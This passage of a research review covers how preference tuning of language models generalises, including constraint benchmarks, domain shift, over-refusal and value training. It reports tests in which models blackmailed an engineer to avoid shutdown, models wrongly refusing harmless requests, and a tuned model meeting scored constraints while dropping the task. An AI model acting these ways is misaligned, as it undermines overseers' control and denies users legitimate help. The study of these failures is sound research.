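Most of the tuning's effect carried over to new constraints. The tuned model scored 44.6 on them, not far below the score of about 49 that Section 4's odds baseline would predict. The tuning removed less than half as large a share of the error as it did on familiar constraints, but the base model also started much lower on the new ones. One likely reason the effect carried over is that training on the IFTrain constraints gives the model practice in skills that IFBench also requires, such as counting and copying.

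Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the number of constraints per tuning prompt. Allowing up to five or six worked better than allowing up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. This resembles the benefit of tuning on sequences in Section 8 and has the same weakness, since a prompt with six constraints gives the model more training than a prompt with one. The experiment didn't keep any pair of constraints out of tuning, so it doesn't show whether a model can combine two that it was tuned on only separately. Testing this would take little work, since IFEval's 25 templates form 300 pairs and programs can already grade them.

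In the first of two smaller experiments, the researchers tuned the model on different numbers from those in the test, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in tuning and 1 to 20 in testing. This gave consistently lower IFEval scores than tuning on the test's own range. Tuning on a wider range that included the test's range did as well or better. In the second experiment, the researchers removed a category of constraints from tuning. Removing the formatting category had little effect, but the model already met 94% of those constraints before tuning. Removing the length category, which started at 69%, hurt performance much more.

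They also compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts. For DPO, checking programs determined the preferences, so the preferred answer in each pair met every constraint and the rejected one missed at least one. GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 on IFBench, so most of its advantage was on constraints the model had practiced.

### When the model drops the task

These scores measure only whether an answer meets the constraints, not whether it does the task. After tuning, one model answered a word problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords in bold without solving anything. When GPT-4.1 rated how well answers served the original request, the tuned model scored lower than the model it started from. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after tuning.

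A constrained request combines two demands, the task and the constraint, and the tuned model sometimes learned to meet only one of them. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a learned preference reward. An answer that met a constraint got a bonus if a reward model also scored it highly, and a penalty if not. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30, which preserves about a quarter of the original gain. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which fits the IFEval score (86.1) much better than the IFBench score. The run stopped after 1,100 steps, so a longer one might have recovered more.

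In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) include the task directly in the reward. Their prompts ask for a document on a given topic, with constraints that include what the text must cover. A language model judges whether the text meets these content constraints. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either IFTrain or their own data, LIFT-Train.

| Benchmark | Base | Tuned on IFTrain | Tuned on LIFT-Train |
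|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

With IFTrain, the median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. LIFT-Train fixed the reward, which prevented this collapse and kept the model on task. The model gained 40 points on LIFT-Train's own benchmark but less than 1 point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, neither of which resembles the tuning data, so little of the improvement transferred to other kinds of instructions.

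### Different ways to combine the same instructions

IFEval combines constraints in only one way, by requiring all of them at once. ComplexBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), has four:

- "And" applies several constraints to the same output.
- "Chain" asks for several tasks in order, each with its own constraints.
- "Selection" makes the right response depend on a condition, for example "if the review is negative, apologize in two sentences, otherwise thank the customer".
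- Nesting puts one of these inside another, such as a chain within one branch of a selection.

These structures can use the same constraints and still require different answers, so they come closer to testing composition than a longer list of constraints does. They are also common in professional instructions, according to the ComplexBench paper.

LIFT-Bench varies something else, which is how much of the answer a constraint applies to. In a structured task, each constraint applies to one section of a document, so that only the history section has to be in German. In a flat task, every constraint applies to the whole response. These are the average scores for six of the 17 models that Goldstein and colleagues tested in 2026:

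| Model | Structured | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse on flat tasks, although those have far fewer constraints in total. Some of the lost points may come from impossible prompts, because the program that writes the tasks doesn't check whether constraints conflict, and conflicts are more likely when all the constraints apply to the same text. But Kimi K3 scored 0.84, so impossible prompts can't account for all of GPT-5.5's shortfall. The two columns also aren't strictly comparable, because flat tasks have no outline to follow.

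GPT-5 nano shows the opposite pattern, apparently because it loses track of constraints when there are many. Goldstein and colleagues held the number of constraints in one section fixed and added more to the rest of the document. GPT-5 nano's score on the unchanged section fell by 5.5% per step, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. This resembles the interference that Section 4 describes between objects in a picture, and the strongest models largely avoid it.

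The same study includes a test close to withholding an arrangement. Goldstein and colleagues tuned Qwen3-32B on structured tasks only, flat tasks only, or a mixture of the same size.

| Tuning data | Score on flat tasks | Score on structured tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.604 | 0.691 |
| Only the other kind of task | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| Both kinds | 0.896 | 0.919 |

Tuning on structured tasks alone gave 69% of the improvement on flat tasks that tuning on the mixture gave. Tuning on flat tasks alone gave 47% of the mixture's improvement on structured tasks. So the gain partly carried over when familiar kinds of constraints applied to the text in an unpracticed way. The reward combined programs with a language-model judge, so this is reward tuning without human preferences. Changing the arrangement also added or removed the outline, which may account for some of the loss.

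### New topics and multi-step requests

Studies that use human preferences mostly change the topic or source of the prompts. An early and influential example, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compares supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, the reward-model pipeline from Section 1, on models built from LLaMA 7B. RLHF started from the supervised model, so the difference between the two is also a gain in this report's sense.

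Both summarization models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. According to GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model did better than the supervised one on both kinds of text, but its score fell by about as much as the supervised model's on news. A small human check makes the RLHF model's advantage on news less certain. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries above reference summaries 24% of the time and the supervised ones 8% of the time, while people preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time. The check covered only 25 articles, so it could have missed a real difference.

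The second task was following instructions, and one of its test sets does involve combinations. Kirk and colleagues had a language model write "sequential or compositional" requests, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and then explaining the choice. RLHF's advantage was clearest on this set. On AlpacaEval, an easier collection of instructions from other sources, both models' performance against reference answers fell by about the same amount.

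Like the TA-Hard result for video in Section 7, this is encouraging but doesn't test withheld combinations. RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which may have made them less likely to skip a step.

But in the summarization task, RLHF also produced much less varied outputs for the same post, by measures of both wording and meaning. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety further. As with the image results in Section 6, this is a concern for anyone who plans to generate many answers and keep the best.

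*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more tuning methods. It tests only new topics and styles. The table shows how often a judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to the reference. PPO is the older reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used.

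| Tuning on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 59.6 | 36.1 | – | – |
| Then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 22.0 |
| Then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.0 | 22.7 |
| Then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.3 | 23.6 |

Karouzos and colleagues focus on the gap between the first two columns, which is 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO. They conclude that DPO specializes too much in its tuning domain, while GRPO avoids this. The gains suggest instead that DPO's gap is large because it did so well on familiar prompts. All three methods improved the news summaries by almost the same amount, and DPO also improved the Reddit summaries a great deal. A small gap can even result from doing badly on familiar prompts, as with PPO, which made the Reddit summaries worse.

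Another of their tests moved from engineering questions to cooking questions and found almost no gap, but tuning had brought little improvement that could be lost. The untuned Llama model had a win rate of 61.4% on cooking questions, and DPO on engineering questions left it at 61.5%. The tuned model sometimes answered like an engineer. For instance, it explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey mainly in terms of fat and smoke. When the judge was told to penalize answers in the wrong style, the score fell to 57.6%.

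The most effective remedy was to have a stronger model write preferred answers for the new domain. This raised the news score to 78.5% with DPO, but it also made the summaries more alike. About 10% followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries.

### Harmless words that look harmful

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to illustrate over-refusal, in which a model declines a safe request because it resembles a dangerous one. To respond correctly, a model has to interpret "kill" together with "process" rather than react to "kill" alone.

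Several benchmarks collect such prompts. XSTest's prompts are handwritten, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. XSB, from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), has 580 prompts and marks the words in each that are likely to cause a refusal. It also has unsafe prompts of each type for comparison. A companion set spreads the context over several turns of conversation.

The unsafe prompts are essential, since a model could pass the safe half by never refusing anything. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of counting only unsafe answers, as Karouzos and colleagues did in their safety experiment. They tuned models on cybercrime requests and tested them on requests about violence. For Llama, supervised tuning and GRPO on cybercrime data both left around 60% of the violence answers flagged as unsafe. With GRPO on a stronger model's answers about violence, only 4.4% were flagged. But a model that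 refused every request would also have no answers flagged, so the test can't show whether the improvement reflects better judgment or just more refusals.

Suppose tuning raises refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 95%. If refusals of harmless look-alikes stay at 5%, the model has become better at telling the two apart. If they rise to 40%, much of the improvement comes from the model refusing more readily overall. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes this over-refusal as a common side effect of stronger safety tuning, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance together.

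*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the side effect to the training examples. A harmful request also contains harmless wording, such as "give me a step-by-step guide". If that wording mostly occurs in requests the model learns to refuse, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain it. In the models' internal representations, wrongly refused requests were closer to these harmless phrases than accepted requests were. The small image model in Section 4 that confused circles with triangles made the same kind of mistake. Preference pairs could teach a model to separate the wording from the harmful content, but only if the data also includes that wording in requests the model should answer.

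### Harmless parts that are harmful together

The reverse problem, in which harmless inputs become dangerous in combination, is easiest to see with pictures. The question "Can I mix these?" is fine with a photo of flour and sugar. A photo of bleach beside an ammonia-based cleaner is also harmless on its own, but asking the same question about it calls for a clear warning because mixing the two produces toxic gas.

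The SIUO benchmark pairs safe text with safe images that can together lead to an unsafe answer. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes HoliSafe as covering five combinations of safe and unsafe inputs, including cases where only the image or only the text is unsafe. Like SIUO, Uni-SafeBench, from *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), includes harmless parts that become harmful together, which it treats as one category.

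A model may fail on these prompts because it misjudges the combination or because it misunderstands the picture. *MSTS* (2025) separates these causes by rewriting each of 400 image-and-text prompts as text alone. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of the text versions, a drop from about 29 answers to 10. GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% in both cases. These rates describe an earlier generation of models, from 2024.

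*SafeGRPO* (2025) trains a model to make the distinction. The model labels the image, then the text, then their combination as safe or unsafe, and answers or refuses according to the last label, so a researcher can see which judgment went wrong. The training signal comes from rules. Human preferences might not teach the same distinction, because people comparing two cheerful answers to the cleaning question might also miss the danger.

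A strict test would include each image and each question in the tuning data but withhold particular pairings of them. Benchmarks for finding safety failures usually don't control which pairings the model saw in tuning, and jailbreaks are a separate issue.

### Teaching the reasons

Developers cannot demonstrate the right behavior in every situation, so some also train models on the principles behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind at Anthropic. The tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

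Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, while these tests involved acting through software tools. This is a naturally occurring case of a missing combination, because the model could use tools and behaved well in conversation, but its safety training hardly ever covered ethical choices during tool use. Kutasov and colleagues now think that such gaps largely caused the bad behavior.

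Supervised training on scenarios much like the tests, using answers in which the model always behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Selecting the training answers with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked worse than selecting them for good behavior, probably because that model couldn't identify good behavior in this setting.

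A much smaller and very different dataset worked as well as the best of these. In it, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gives advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself or takes any action. The principles therefore carried over from advising to acting. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct rose to 19%, so the quality of the explanations mattered a great deal.

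Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety prompts also sped up improvement on the tests during reward tuning, even though the tools were useless for the requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that covering more combinations helps a real assistant. But the tests measure transfer to new situations, and the researchers didn't withhold specific pairs of principles or settings from training.

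Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and got weaker results. They invented a charter with seven rules for assigning crews to trading voyages. They first trained models on documents about all seven rules, then on worked examples of only five. The table shows how often the models followed the other two.

| Model | Without charter documents | With charter documents |
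|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Reading about a rule helped, but not reliably, and it helped less when the documents described the two rules without examples of models following them. The fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate these two rules, so the rules are new concepts and this experiment doesn't test combinations either. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples fit both the charter and simple profit-seeking, and the model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. After the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favor profit, this fell to 13%. Neither study is mainly about preference tuning, and Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading companies.

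### Combining values and preferences

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, come closer to testing combinations of preferences. They used DPO to tune models on one value at a time, such as honesty, with 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. Their tests put two values in conflict and measure which one the model acts on. They score improvement as a share of the remaining gap, as this report does.

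Tuning models on one value changed how they handled others, and the values' names and descriptions hardly predicted how. The similarity between two written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the transfer, compared with 0.45 for the similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values. Two principles can therefore sound alike to a developer and still have quite different effects in training.

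Each of these models was trained on a single value, so the conflict tests show how training on one value affects another, not whether two values learned separately work together. Liu and colleagues point out that testing combinations directly would take too many training runs. With 49 values, there are 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples.

A smaller design would be enough for users' stated preferences. Tuning could cover answers that are brief and formal, brief and full of examples, or detailed and formal. The test could then ask for detailed answers full of examples, and people would judge whether each answer met both preferences. A model that had learned each preference separately should do nearly as well on this withheld pair as on the trained pairs. Tuning would help little on the withheld pair if the model had learned only to be agreeable in general.

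### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't tell whether a combination is new to a closed model such as GPT-5.5. A high score on LIFT-Bench could come from combining familiar constraints, practice on similar documents, or better general ability. Developers also usually don't release the version from just before preference tuning, so outsiders can't calculate how much the tuning improved the score.

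Scores on public benchmarks become harder to interpret over time. Pyatkin and colleagues released training constraints and code along with IFBench, so a later closed model's high score may reflect targeted training.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high scores. If a model reliably follows two instructions separately but fails when they occur together, it has trouble combining them, regardless of what its training data contained. The cause remains unknown, since the base model may have failed in the same way.

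Models with open training data allow a better test. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are public, so researchers can search them for pairs of constraints, remove some pairs, and repeat the fine-tuning. The search has to cover paraphrases as well as exact wording, because "keep it under 100 words" and "no more than a short paragraph" can teach much the same constraint.
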